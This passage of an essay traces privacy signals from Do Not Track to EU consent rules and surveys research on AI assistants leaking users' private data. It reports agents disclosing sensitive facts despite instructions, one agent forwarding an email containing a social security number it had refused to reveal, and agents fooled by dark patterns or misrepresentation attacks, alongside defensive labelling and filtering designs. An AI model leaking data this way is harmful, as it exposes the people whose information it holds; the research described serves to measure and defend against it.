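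The GDPR already lets people object to the use of their data "by automated means". On that basis, a Berlin court ruled in 2023 that LinkedIn could not tell its users that it ignored Do Not Track. The signal therefore gained some legal effect in Germany more than four years after W3C had abandoned it. In April 2025, Germany also introduced a system of approved services that store users' consent choices. Websites are free to ignore these services, and this was also the main weakness of Do Not Track.

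In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to require websites to accept machine-readable choices, including consent. Makers of all but small browsers would have to let users send these choices. Media companies would be exempt because they depend on advertising, so consent banners would probably remain on news sites. Websites would have two years to adapt and browser makers four. The proposal needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

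*Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) examines whether the existing American signal could replace the banners. It cites a study in which switching on GPC cut the number of stubborn tracking cookies by 30 percent on average, and rejecting the banners on later visits removed a further 32 percent. The signal helps, but for now people would still have to deal with the banners.

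### The assistant as the leak

Langheinrich's privacy assistant stored its owner's preferences and communicated with services on her behalf. An AI assistant does that too, but it also holds her emails, calendar and medical appointments, and it writes freely to other people. Whether it protects her privacy depends on how well it judges what belongs in each message. Researchers usually measure this against "contextual integrity", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to her pharmacist but not to her landlord.

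Shao and colleagues found in 2024 that models could often correctly identify a disclosure as wrong but still make it when acting as agents. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26 percent of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah et al., 2025) tested models that remember their users. The researchers invented profiles with more than 100 facts each, and each fact was necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others. Some models disclosed up to 69 percent of the facts they should have withheld. GPT-5 disclosed only 0.1 percent on a single task, but 9.6 percent over 40 tasks, and 25.1 percent when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. Telling models to be careful made them share nearly everything or nearly nothing. The accumulation is worrying for an always-on assistant, which may complete 40 tasks in a few days.

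Agents also leak to one another. In *MAGPIE* (2025), Juneja and colleagues had agents with private information work together on shared problems. GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1 percent of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7 percent, although they were instructed not to share it. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave agents email accounts and lasting memory and let twenty researchers test them for two weeks. One agent refused to reveal a social security number from an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when asked.

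The benchmarks use invented people, and models have improved since 2025, so current assistants probably leak less. But in the case of the forwarded email, the agent had recognised that the number was sensitive and still did not connect this with the second request.

### Agents as guardians

For narrow tasks, software can still do the job Langheinrich had in mind. Consent-O-Matic, a browser extension from Aarhus University, fills in cookie banners according to its user's stored choices. Californians can appoint an agent to send privacy requests for them, and Consumer Reports built an app, Permission Slip, for asking companies to delete users' data or stop selling it. Both tools follow fixed instructions, and the law requires companies to answer the app's requests.

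A general AI agent would be more flexible, but it may be easier to mislead. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested web agents on 700 tasks with "dark patterns", designs that push visitors towards a choice they did not intend, such as a hidden "reject" button. The designs worked on agents in more than 70 percent of tasks, compared with 31 percent for people, and larger models were more susceptible. An agent told to refuse cookies would meet these designs every day.

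Another kind of guardian protects the user from her own assistant. In *AirGapAgent* (2024), Bagdasarian and colleagues at Google put a separate model in front of the assistant to pass on only the data the task needed. When an outsider misrepresented the situation, an ordinary agent's protection of user data fell from 94 percent to 45 percent. With the filter, protection was 97 percent under the same attack, because the assistant could not reveal data it had never received.

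### What assistants' permissions record and enforce

When someone connects a mailbox to an assistant, the usual permission records the service, the allowed actions (such as reading or sending), and sometimes an expiry date. It does not record a purpose or who may receive the contents, both of which a P3P policy had to state. "May read and send email" therefore permits both the message to the pharmacist and the one to the landlord.

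Several research systems add what is missing by labelling data. Under one rule in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), an agent may send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read them. In *APPA* (2026), a label consists of a set and a trust level, and when an agent combines two pieces of information, the result keeps only what the two sets share and the lower level of trust. Suppose the sets list permitted readers. If Ana and her doctor may read a test result, and Ana, her doctor and her boss may read her calendar, then only Ana and her doctor may read a text based on both, and the system blocks it from going to her boss. The model cannot grant itself an exception, and a log that the system can add to but not edit records what happened, much like the usage log in pawS. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes enforcing such rules where Langheinrich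 put them, in the underlying data systems instead of in the agent.

Labels are hard to use in practice with a language model because it mixes everything it reads. After an hour in Ana's inbox, every sentence it writes may carry the strictest label of anything it read there, even in a note to her boss about lunch. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. The usual fix is to let the owner release particular information for a particular purpose, but this adds approval prompts, which people tend to click through.

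Who counts as the owner also matters. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a design with one data subject, whose consent can authorise an outside recipient. If Ana's friend writes to her about an illness, the message is in Ana's mailbox, and the system has no way to take the friend's consent into account, whereas a pawS beacon requested the visitor's consent.
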